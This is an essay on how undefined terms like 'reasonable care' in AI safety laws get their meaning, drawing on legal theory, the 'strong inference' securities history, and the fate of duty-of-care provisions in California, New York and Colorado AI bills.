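# Undefined terms in AI laws and how they affect what developers do

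## What an undefined legal term leaves to be decided

Laws on artificial intelligence often impose a duty without specifying what it requires. They use open terms, of which "reasonable care" is the best known, and somebody has to decide what those terms mean after the legislature has voted. There are many AI laws to interpret. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150 of them, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

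If a law says only that a developer must use reasonable care to prevent severe harm from its model, a lawyer can't tell the engineers what they have to do to comply. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed a similar duty. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted the same year, required reasonable care to protect against algorithmic discrimination.

An undefined term such as "severe harm" leaves open which harms count. Naming a specific harm doesn't fully settle the question. Colorado's law names algorithmic discrimination, but Curl and Rozenshtein point out that researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible with one another. The term also leaves open how likely a harm must be before a developer has to guard against it, whether one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

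An undefined term can also leave open what precautions a developer must take. California's SB 243 requires chatbot developers to take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit output in conversations with minors. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, notes that this phrase doesn't specify the acceptable error rate, how well the filter must resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), or how much performance a company must give up. A stricter filter blocks more innocent requests, and the statute doesn't specify how to weigh those against the explicit output that a looser filter would miss.

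It may also be unclear whose precautions count. Data providers, model developers and fine-tuners all contribute to the systems that Yoo (2026) describes in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*. A developer might argue that a user who jailbreaks the model has broken the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow that defense only when the jailbreak is sophisticated, but "sophisticated" is also an open term.

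An undefined term can also leave open which date matters. If a company releases a model in March, somebody publishes a new attack in June, and the injury comes in October, a court has to decide whether to judge the company by what it could have known in March. Curl finds the same gap in California's AB 853, which requires large platforms to label AI-generated content "to the extent technically feasible." If this means feasible at deployment, a platform can ignore better methods that appear later, but if the duty is continuous, the platform never quite knows whether it complies. The answer may also depend on who decides, since a jury, an attorney general and an agency engineer could each give a different and defensible one.

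### Ambiguity, vagueness and delegation

An ambiguous provision has a few distinct meanings, often two. California's AB 621, on pornographic deepfakes, requires express written consent with a general description of the material. If the person depicted agreed informally but signed nothing, there was no consent under a strict reading, while under a flexible one the missing form is only evidence about the creator's state of mind. A court can resolve the ambiguity by choosing one reading.

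Vagueness can't be resolved by choosing from a list of readings. "Reasonable measures" clearly covers some cases and clearly excludes others, but there is no line between them. *Vagueness as Impossibility* describes vague statutes as those with no set, discernible meaning. It adds that an American court can strike down a statute as void for vagueness, whereas nobody has contended that mere ambiguity violates due process.

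With delegation, the legislature leaves the content of a requirement open and names somebody to supply it. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a federal regulator set the safety standards for frontier AI, drawing on industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. Under such a law, a developer knows whom to ask what the standards require. Laws often combine delegation with vagueness, as when a statute tells an agency to require "adequate" testing.

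People commonly call all three "ambiguity," and courts also conflate them. From here on, the word means any of the three, except where the difference between them changes the outcome.

### Rules and standards of conduct

A legislature that dislikes open terms can write a number instead. The usual explanation for why legislatures don't always do this comes from the law-and-economics scholar Louis Kaplow. His *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards of conduct, whose content is set afterwards, when somebody judges a case. In his example of water pollution, a rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard of conduct bans the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

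Rules and standards differ in degree, and a statute's wording can mislead. Kaplow notes that if everyone knows judges will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the ban on "hazardous" releases works almost exactly like the list, even though the statute itself hasn't changed. Rules can also be more finely tuned than standards. Tax codes, for example, are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what a fair tax payment would be.

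The cost argument is that the choice between a rule and a standard of conduct depends largely on how often the question comes up. A speed limit, for example, is applied so often that it quickly recovers the cost of drafting it. Drafting a rule on chemical spills is expensive because somebody has to study every substance in advance, including those that no factory will ever spill. A standard costs less to draft, but using it is expensive because each company has to guess what it requires and each court has to work it out. Suppose a sound rule on model testing costs $5 million more to draft than the phrase "reasonable testing", and saves $200,000 in lawyers, experts and court time whenever somebody would otherwise have to work out what the phrase means. The rule pays for itself at the 25th use.

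Frontier AI at first seems poorly suited to rules. ARI confines its plan to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers", so the work of drafting rules would be spread over few parties. The technology also changes so fast that a legislature may have to redo that work repeatedly. For example, distillation could make the numerical threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk, outdated. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but a company can distill a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it. Curl points out that the smaller model can rival the large one with far less computing, and so it may fall outside the definition.

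The cost argument depends on how often somebody has to apply the duty, rather than on the number of developers. A developer applies it at every release, every major update and every decision to ship with a known flaw, so a handful of companies could apply it more than 25 times in a year. A worse problem is that a standard of conduct gets its content from cases, and catastrophes are, one hopes, rare. Until a case arrives, the duty stays as open as it was on the day of enactment, and companies have to guess what it requires. A case that follows a catastrophe would clarify the duty too late to help the people who were hurt.

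In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) try to get the benefits of both principles and rules by using them in sequence. They would begin mostly with high-level principles and move toward rules as knowledge accumulates. Meanwhile, regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, and regulators would urgently build up their expertise. They acknowledge that this approach depends on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can tolerate regulatory uncertainty. They concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions might do better with more rules. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest,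 which makes oversight indispensable because without it companies could interpret loose principles in their own favor.

### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

Reasonable care means the precautions that a prudent actor would take in the circumstances. Falling short of them is negligence. Under California's standard jury instruction, which the law firm Nakase Wade reproduces in *401. Basic Standard of Care* (2003), people are negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something that such a person would do. Jurors must decide how that person would have acted, so the instruction leaves most of the standard for them to define.

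European drafting has been no more informative. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, abandoned in early 2025, defined a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law" to avoid damage to protected interests such as life and property. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a proposal on frontier AI risk, finds this definition useful, but it leaves the required conduct to be set by other laws. According to the same paper, US courts often start from custom and existing standards, but they do not excuse an unreasonable practice because it is customary.

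Expertise raises the standard of care. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a "reasonable AI developer" as a prudent expert who understands how the company's models fail and acts on what the company learns from its systems. A court could look for evidence of care in design choices: whether the safeguards are robust or brittle, whether a human can oversee the system, and what constraints the developer chose in training. The court would still have to decide how robust the safeguards must be.

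Unreasonable risk is different from reasonable care, although statutes and bills often use the two phrases together, as SB 1047 did. Reasonable care concerns a developer's conduct. An unreasonable risk is a remaining danger too great to accept, usually after somebody has weighed it against the benefits or the cost of reducing it. A careless company may have a harmless model, and a developer could run every test that a careful expert would run and still have a model too dangerous to release. The testing would be no defense under a flat ban on unreasonable risk, whereas under a duty of reasonable care the parties would argue over whether releasing the model was itself careless.

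### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to express reasonable care as a formula comes from a legal case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier along with five other barges. A tanker's propeller made a hole in it, and it sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose. The court had to decide whether his absence was a failure of care by the barge's owner.

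Hand (1947), the judge in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Hand put no figures into his formula. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, absent an excuse, and he left the question of nights open.

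Suppose an extra round of testing before a model's release would cost the developer $20 million, including the cost of delay, and would reliably catch a flaw that could otherwise cause $10 billion of damage. One expert puts the chance of that damage at 1 percent. P × L is then $100 million, five times the cost of the testing, so a developer that skips it is negligent. Another expert, equally qualified, puts the chance at 0.01 percent. P × L is then $1 million, a twentieth of the cost, and the developer can skip the testing without being negligent. The outcome of the case therefore depends on whether the court puts the chance above or below 0.2 percent, the point at which P × L equals the cost of the testing.

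Experts disagree widely about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants, a mix of specialists and generalist forecasters, who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all of them specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The skeptics, mostly forecasters with strong track records, put it far lower. These estimates cover a whole technology over most of a century, so no court could use one to decide a case about a single model. But if people cannot agree about the total risk after working through it together, there is little reason to expect them to agree about one release. Judge Hand could reason from a harbor full of barges, but the maker of a new model has no comparable experience to draw on for harms that have never happened.

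The other two letters are also open to dispute. B might cover only the developer's own costs, or it might include losses to other people. Suppose the delay also keeps a diagnostic tool from patients who would have gained $200 million from it. Counting their loss raises B to $220 million, and the testing is then no longer required even at the 1 percent estimate. The traditional version of the test excludes such losses to outsiders. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which notes that scholars dispute the formula as a definition of negligence, warns against a related maneuver, in which a developer's lawyers treat a model's benefits as predictable and its harms as impossible to foresee. This inflates one side of the inequality and shrinks the other.

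California's jury instruction contains no equation. Jurors consider what a careful person would have done, and nobody has to give them a value for P. The formula helps locate a disagreement, but it doesn't help anyone find the numbers.

### Who supplies the content

Four kinds of body give undefined terms their meaning, at very different speeds. Courts rule on what a particular defendant should have done, and Curl expects conflicting rulings and years of litigation before "something resembling clarity" emerges. Agencies issue guidance, which can appear within months, and binding regulations, which commonly take a year or more. Standards bodies publish technical standards, which set out how to build, test or manage something and usually take years to produce. A developer that had followed one could point to it in its defense. Companies write safety frameworks, which describe how they assess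 and limit severe risks, and can finish them as quickly as they can draft them. SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans, as the National Law Review explains.

So the first written interpretation of an undefined term usually comes from the company that has to comply with it. That interpretation can also influence what courts and other slower bodies decide later. Curl observes that what counts as reasonable often depends on prevailing industry practice, so once most chatbot companies have settled on one kind of filter, a plaintiff will have a hard time persuading a judge that "reasonable measures" required a better one.

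## Why legislators leave terms undefined

Legislators have several reasons for leaving terms undefined, even though they know that someone else will interpret them and that the first to do so may be the company that has to obey the law. The reason matters because a term left undefined out of ignorance may get a definition as people learn more, but one left undefined as part of a political bargain probably won't.

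### Motives and the traces they leave

Most statutes are compromises, and when legislators disagree, a bill may need ambiguous wording to get enough votes, as Robinson (2013) writes in *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations of Ambiguous Statutory Provisions*. Suppose one group of legislators wants AI developers to submit to outside audits, and another wants the companies' own tests to be enough. Neither group has a majority, and each would rather have no law than the other's version. A bill that names either method fails. A bill that requires "adequate testing" can pass, because each group has some chance of getting its way in court. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* calls this a judicial lottery.

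A group may vote for a bill with an undefined term even if it expects a court to choose the other group's meaning. Suppose the first group values audits at 10, no law at 0 and self-testing at −4. If it sees a 40 percent chance that a court will require audits, the bill is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 to it. The second group can be just as pessimistic about its own chances and vote yes for the same reason. Agreement is harder when the groups dislike each other's versions more. If each valued the other's version at −10, each would need better than even odds, so both would vote yes only if at least one had overestimated its chances. A deal like this should leave evidence of the disagreement, such as an earlier draft that named one of the methods, or supporters who describe the same phrase in opposite ways.

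An open term can also help a legislator avoid blame. In the stronger version of this theory, as Law & Liberty describes it, legislators who want a policy their voters would dislike write a provision that they expect a court or agency to read as establishing that policy, then deny that they meant it. In the weaker version, they have no particular reading in mind and want somebody else to decide. Robinson adds that a member who oversees the relevant agency may prefer an open term because it lets the member shape the regulations later, in exchange for an interest group's support. Evidence for any of this is hard to find because the tactic works only if nobody can prove it. A legislator who denounces an agency's reading but never introduces a bill to reverse it looks suspicious, but may simply expect the bill to fail.

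Legislators sometimes leave a term undefined because drafting takes time they could spend on other bills, constituents or campaigning, and each extra hour adds less clarity than the one before. They therefore stop when the text is clear enough for their own purposes, which may be well short of what a company needs in order to comply. If haste is the cause, the legislative record should contain no debate about the term. A hurried bill should also be sloppy throughout, whereas one shaped by bargaining may be precise everywhere except on the disputed point.

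Legislators may also not know enough to define a technical term. By leaving it open, they can pass the question to an agency with the relevant expertise. If they do, the statute will normally give the agency power to make regulations. This explanation is less convincing when a statute names no agency and leaves the term to courts. A jury is unlikely to know more than a legislative committee about how well a chatbot's filter should resist jailbreaks, although it has the advantage of considering a particular filter and a particular injury.

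Finally, a legislature may leave a term undefined so that the law outlasts the technology. Robinson uses an old legal hypothetical about a housekeeper who sends a servant to buy soup meat. If she specifies skinless chicken breast from one deli, and the deli has run out, the soup has no meat. If she tells the servant to decide what's for dinner, she may get pancakes. "Soup meat" lets the servant buy whatever suitable meat is available, but still rules out pancakes. A legislature with this motive might say in the statute that it expects the technology to change, or order a periodic review. But it could also write a number and let an agency update it, so wanting a durable law doesn't by itself explain why a duty has no number.

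### A text that lets both sides win

*Statutes with Multiple Personality Disorders* (Grundfest and Pritchard, 2002) takes the coalition motive furthest, arguing that ambiguity is most useful to legislators when a text credibly supports several inconsistent readings. Members with opposing views can then each claim to have won, and their claims stay credible as long as courts keep issuing conflicting rulings.

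This puts the legislature in a contest with the judges. If courts could reliably find one meaning in any text, a vague compromise would be worthless, because each side could work out in advance who had won. So legislators have a reason to write provisions that the usual methods of interpretation can't resolve. Judges can improve their methods in response, though some may not want to, since a vague statute gives them more discretion. Grundfest and Pritchard see no theoretical reason why either branch should generally prevail, so they treat the question as empirical.

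Testing this idea requires an unusual statute, one that Congress made ambiguous on purpose and that many judges interpreted before a higher court settled its meaning. The Supreme Court rarely interprets the same language twice, and there are too few appeals courts for statistical analysis, but trial courts can supply enough decisions. If they converge quickly on one reading, judges have resolved the ambiguity, and if their readings stay scattered, Congress has succeeded in preserving it. Grundfest and Pritchard found such a statute in securities law.

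### The "strong inference" clause

Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 to discourage meritless suits by shareholders who accuse a company of fraud. The Act requires their complaint to set out specific facts that support a "strong inference" of fraudulent intent. A complaint that falls short is dismissed before the shareholders can demand the company's internal documents, so the meaning of "strong" can determine whether a suit proceeds.

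Perino (2006), in *Law, Ideology, and Strategy in Judicial Decision Making*, traces the wording to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Shareholders there could meet the standard with specific facts showing that the defendants had both the motive and the opportunity to commit fraud. Lawyers generally regarded this as the strictest test then in use. Republicans, who had campaigned on securities litigation reform and won control of Congress in 1994, nonetheless added language to the report on the final bill suggesting that the new standard was even stricter, stating that the committee did not intend to codify the Second Circuit's case law. President Clinton said he would accept a standard no stricter than the Second Circuit's, and cited the report as a reason for his veto, which Congress overrode.

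Three years later, to get the White House's approval for a related statute, Congress agreed to state in that statute's legislative history that the 1995 act had been meant to codify the Second Circuit standard after all. Each side then had an official document that supported it. Many courts disregarded the later document, as courts usually do when a legislature describes what an earlier law meant.

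Perino collected 268 trial court decisions from January 1996 to July 2004 in which the judge had no binding ruling from the appeals court above.

| What the court decided | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit test: motive and opportunity can be enough | 101 | 37.7% |
| No choice: the complaint passes or fails under any test | 86 | 32.1% |
| Intermediate: motive and opportunity are sometimes enough | 64 | 23.9% |
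| Strictest: motive and opportunity are never enough | 17 | 6.3% |

By Grundfest and Pritchard's criterion, this looks like a success for Congress. Perino reports that, in their sample of 167 interpretations, they found judges appointed by Presidents Carter, Ford and Nixon more likely to adopt a reading that favored shareholders. Two of those presidents were Republicans, so a simple party split can't explain the pattern. In Perino's own data, liberal and conservative judges were significantly more likely to choose the intermediate reading if the appeals court above them had the opposite leaning. He infers that they compromised in the hope that the appeals court would accept the result. He found weaker evidence that precedent and legal reasoning explained the choice, although he says that a vague statute with no controlling authority is a severe test for that theory.

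The appeals courts split three ways. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2007) reports the Seventh Circuit's account of the split, in which the Second and Third Circuits accepted motive and opportunity, the Ninth and Eleventh demanded more, and the rest took a middle position. But Perino, reading the same Eleventh Circuit decision, puts that court in the middle group instead.

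The Supreme Court took up the question in a case against Tellabs, a maker of equipment for fiber-optic networks. Shareholders alleged that its chief executive had told them demand for the main product was strong when it was falling, and that a new product was shipping when it wasn't. The stock had dropped from a high of $67 to $15.87. The trial court dismissed the complaint, but the Seventh Circuit revived it, asking only whether a reasonable person could infer the required intent from the alleged facts.

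In June 2007, the Court rejected that approach in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd* and told judges to weigh the innocent explanations too. A complaint survives only if a reasonable person would find the inference of fraud "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference," so shareholders can proceed when the two inferences are equally compelling. Justices Scalia and Alito thought that a strong inference had to be more plausible than the innocent one. Justice Stevens, dissenting, preferred the "probable cause" standard from criminal law and observed that the open wording had given the courts "significant lawmaking authority."

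The Court's answer, which came after eleven and a half years, was ambiguous too. *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* explains why with an example adapted from Scalia. Somebody steals a jade falcon from a room to which three people had equal access, and the owner sues one of them. If a court compares the inference that she is the thief with the inferences against the other two combined, the odds are one in three and the suit fails. If it compares her with each of the others separately, she is as likely to be the thief as either of them, and the suit goes ahead. The phrase "any opposing inference" fits both methods, and the opinions contain evidence for each. *Do Differences in Pleading Standards Cause Forum Shopping in Securities Class Actions?* also concludes that the Court avoided the hard issues and that the appeals courts' different readings survived.

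This history is a reason to doubt that litigation will clarify an AI statute. Judges had hundreds of chances to interpret "strong inference," but they will have very few to interpret a duty that matters mainly after a catastrophe.

### What congressional drafters say

Court decisions can show that a clause was ambiguous, but they are poor evidence of why. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 congressional staff members who write legislation, out of roughly 650 lawyers who worked for committees or for the two chambers' professional drafting offices. The interviews took place over five months in 2011 and 2012, and everyone was asked the same 171 questions. The sample was split almost evenly between the House and Senate. Of those interviewed, 54 worked for Democrats, 52 for Republicans and 31 in nonpartisan jobs.

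Nearly all the drafters recognized the same reasons for ambiguity: the need for consensus (99 percent), the complexity of the issue (93 percent), lack of time (92 percent) and a wish to delegate decisions to agencies (91 percent). Courts at the time often deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but the drafters did not strongly identify this deference as a reason for leaving terms ambiguous.

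The survey shows that the motives coexist, so evidence of haste doesn't rule out a compromise. But it can't be used to rank the motives, because every figure is above 90 percent. A respondent who had seen one vague compromise in a whole career could also give the same answer as one who saw one every week.

When drafters were asked which gaps they meant agencies to fill, 99 percent included details of implementation and 93 percent included matters within the agency's expertise. Only 28 percent included major policy questions, and 33 percent included questions of major political significance. This counts against the theory that legislators routinely hand off their most painful choices. One respondent said that political sensitivity pushes the legislature toward more specific text. Distrust of an agency can have the same effect. Another respondent recalled that the drafters of a 2008 law on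 consumer products left little ambiguity because they knew the agency had problems. However, one conceded that "sometimes you have to punt," and staff have an interest in describing their employers as responsible.

How much safety the maker of a frontier model owes the public looks more like a major policy question than an implementation detail. If Congress left that question open, the drafters' answers suggest it would more likely be because members couldn't agree than because they were happy to delegate it.

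This evidence is limited because the respondents were volunteers, who were older and came from higher-ranked law schools than a comparison group of their colleagues. They also worked in Congress, whereas SB 53, SB 243 and Colorado's AI Act came from state legislatures, whose drafters may behave differently. Manning (2015), replying to the survey, calls its findings illuminating but argues that they don't overcome the older doubt about whether a legislature has an intention at all. That doubt applies to calling a vague term "deliberate," since some members may have chosen it on purpose while others never noticed it. The useful question is whether the people who controlled the wording chose it.

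### Who benefits and who pays

Robinson compares ambiguous legislation to a market failure. Legislators save time and compromise more easily, while most of the burden falls on others. Courts have to work out what the text means, litigants pay to argue about it, and businesses have to plan without knowing the answer. One of his examples is the US Freedom of Information Act, which protects certain records if releasing them would invade "personal privacy." AT&T claimed this protection for itself, as a corporation. Congress could have settled the point by saying whether "personal" included companies. It didn't, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court, which ruled against AT&T.

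Undefined terms also make legislators less accountable. A legislator can take credit for passing an AI safety law, then blame a judge when the law turns out to require something unpopular or very little. Few voters will spend the time to find out who made the decision.

Robinson proposes that courts defer to any reasonable reading that all of a statute's original sponsors and co-sponsors agree on, so that legislators do some of the interpreting. This might help when a term is vague because the bill was drafted in haste. It would help less when the term was left vague as a compromise, because sponsors from both sides of the dispute would still disagree, while sponsors from only one side could get from the court what they had given up to pass the bill.

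Robinson thinks a legislature should clearly prefer a vague bill to no bill. This defense of open terms is persuasive when the disputed phrase is a small part of a statute whose other provisions work without it. For example, a law might require developers to report serious incidents by a fixed deadline and also to take "reasonable" precautions. The reporting duty is worth having whatever "reasonable" turns out to mean. The defense is less persuasive when the open term is the law's main duty, because legislators have then agreed on little except that somebody else should decide what the law requires.

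Undefined terms also leave room to learn, and Schuett and colleagues assume this in their plan to move from principles to rules. But someone has to fill in the details later, and Grundfest and Pritchard's argument suggests that legislators may not want to, because clarifying the text would reveal which side had lost. When Congress returned to the term "strong inference" in 1998, it left the text unchanged and added a second account of its meaning that contradicted the first.

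### Telling deliberate from unavoidable vagueness

A legislature may leave a term undefined because nobody has a workable definition when it votes. A definition is workable only if somebody could check compliance with it. Without one, the vagueness is unavoidable, even if legislators also hope to gain from it. For example, a law could ban any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, but nobody knows how to measure that chance, so leaving the number out doesn't show that legislators wanted the law to be vague. Algorithmic fairness, by contrast, has at least 21 definitions, and a legislature that picks none of them may be avoiding a choice about whom to protect.

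Earlier drafts can also show whether legislators left a term undefined on purpose. If a bill once contained a definition and later lost it, that is good evidence of a deliberate choice. It is only fair evidence of strategic ambiguity, since drafters also delete definitions because they are bad. What replaced the definition and who wanted the change can help distinguish the two. If a vaguer phrase went in and a group that had opposed the bill then dropped its opposition, the most likely explanation is a bargain.

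Rejected amendments should be interpreted with similar care. A vote against a proposed definition shows that members knew the term was undefined, but they may have disliked that definition or suspected that its sponsor wanted to defeat the bill. If they rejected both a strict definition and a lenient one, that would be much stronger evidence that the majority preferred to leave the term undefined.

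Drafters' statements are the most direct evidence of why a term was left undefined, but also the easiest to fake. Those made before the vote deserve more weight than those made afterwards, when people are trying to influence the courts. Congress's 1998 statement about "strong inference" came three years late and as part of a deal with the White House, so it reveals little about what anyone meant in 1995. Contradictory statements from a bill's supporters suggest that the phrase was covering a disagreement. Some odd wording is not strategic, however. In the second article on their survey, Bressman and Gluck report that drafters repeatedly said that personnel, structure and process shape the details of a text.

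On this test, the vagueness of "strong inference" was probably deliberate. The Second Circuit had already been applying a workable definition. The committee took that court's phrase but, in its report, disavowed the case law that gave the phrase its meaning. Its reasons are less certain. Republicans alone lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so an explicitly higher bar might have lost them votes they needed. They may also have hoped the courts would set the higher bar so that they didn't have to write it into the statute.

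The successive drafts of recent AI bills are public, so anyone can check whether legislators deleted a definition or voted down an amendment that would have added one. The reason for leaving "reasonable care" undefined will be one of the harder ones to determine. Courts have used the term for so long that legislators may sincerely believe it already has a definition and never propose one. The record would then show no deletion or rejected amendment, but it would look the same if legislators had made an unwritten deal to leave the term undefined.

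## What happened to broad safety duties in American AI bills

Legislatures in California, New York and Colorado have each passed a bill with a broad safety duty for AI developers, but none of these duties is in force. A governor vetoed one bill, and legislators removed the duties from the other two after they became law.

| Bill | Open duty | Who objected | What replaced it | End of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
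| California SB 1047 | "Reasonable care" to prevent severe harm | Industry associations, start-ups and Governor Gavin Newsom | A year later, SB 53's published frameworks and incident reports | Veto, September 29, 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act | No deployment that creates "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed on condition that legislators amend it | Published frameworks and incident reports | Amendment, March 27, 2026 |
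| Colorado SB 24-205 | "Reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination | Governor Jared Polis, industry and the developer xAI | SB 26-189's notices, explanations and human review | Repeal, May 14, 2026 |

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or likely to perform as well as those. Under the March 2024 version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination," meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. One such capability was helping somebody do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that couldn't exclude the possibility had to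 adopt safeguards, and could not train or release the model while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

The bill didn't specify how much risk was unreasonable, but it created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, that could have helped settle the question. The Division would have issued standards "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks," accredited private certifiers and proposed model jury instructions for lawsuits by injured people. Those instructions could have described what a careful AI developer does.

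By the summer, the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. In mid-August, Wiener changed this to "reasonable care" throughout. The best account of why is Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, so he had a stake in how people understood the change. He wrote that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm, so the bill should focus on testing and reducing risk.

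"Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care" could lead to different results. Suppose a developer runs every test that experts know of, and the model then helps somebody build a weapon by a method no expert had considered. The state could argue under "reasonable assurance" that the developer had vouched for something it didn't know, while under "reasonable care" the developer could answer that even a careful developer wouldn't have tested for that method. The amendments also listed factors for judging reasonable care, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol and of its investigation of risks, but a court would still have had to decide how good the protocol needed to be.

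It isn't clear who asked for the phrase "reasonable care." Calvin mentions talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a TechCrunch report that many of the amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. But TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* includes the phrase in a list of other changes, without saying who asked for it.

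Anthropic liked the result. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the bill's pros and cons in a letter that Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes. He counted "clarifying the standard of care" among the pros and approved of making every company adopt a safety protocol "whose details are up to them." So at least one developer thought an open term could make the law clearer, and welcomed the freedom it left.

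The same amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division. An existing state agency took over three of its tasks: issuing safety guidance, updating the computing threshold and regulating auditors. Calvin doesn't mention the jury instructions. The amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. This left fewer ways to establish what "reasonable care" meant before something went wrong.

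Supporters argued that the duty was nothing new. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill," and Calvin calls reasonable care the most common standard in existing tort law. Opponents argued that nobody could know what reasonable care would require of a company training a frontier model.

A long-standing duty can still be unclear when applied to a new activity. If this duty already applied to AI developers, they still faced that uncertainty after the bill was defeated. The bill would have changed the consequences of violating the duty by allowing the attorney general to sue. In the March version, the penalty was up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A company could reasonably tolerate a vague duty in private lawsuits and still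 object to the same duty with those penalties attached.

The final bill passed the state Senate by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, but he did not complain that "reasonable care" was vague.

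Governor Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was to its numerical thresholds. That objection can't have been decisive by itself, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also determines which models it covers by the amount of computing used to train them.

### SB 53 without a duty of care

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency. Wiener built SB 53 around transparency too. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

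SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. About every three months, large developers send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

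California dropped its plan for the state to enforce a duty of reasonable care. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to take such care, or to hold back a model that is too dangerous to release. A developer breaks the law by departing from its own published framework, and companies and their critics already dispute what counts as a departure. A person injured by a model in California can still sue its developer for negligence under the Civil Code, and a court would then have to decide what reasonable care required.

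### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill was stricter than a duty of care because it contained a flat ban. If the deployment of a frontier model would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm," a large developer could not go ahead with it, however careful it had been.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. The law firm Cooley compares the two versions in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, contains no ban on deployment. The legislature removed the ban rather than defining "unreasonable" or substituting a milder duty of reasonable care. It copied California's law, in places almost word for word, and required developers to publish frameworks and report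 incidents. It also gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services power to write regulations, which California's law does not do.

The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Colorado's duty against discrimination

SB 24-205 dealt with a different kind of harm, discrimination. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or some other important opportunity. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination." Companies that followed a recognized risk-management framework would have had some protection.

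Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024 despite objecting to its "complex compliance regime," and soon formed a working group to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In August 2025, legislators delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Then xAI sued, and the attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. The narrower replacement, SB 26-189, passed both houses by overwhelming majorities. Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, less than seven weeks before companies would have had to comply with the old law.

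The new law removes the duty of care and the impact assessments and risk-management programs that came with it. A business must now tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role, and it must let them correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision.

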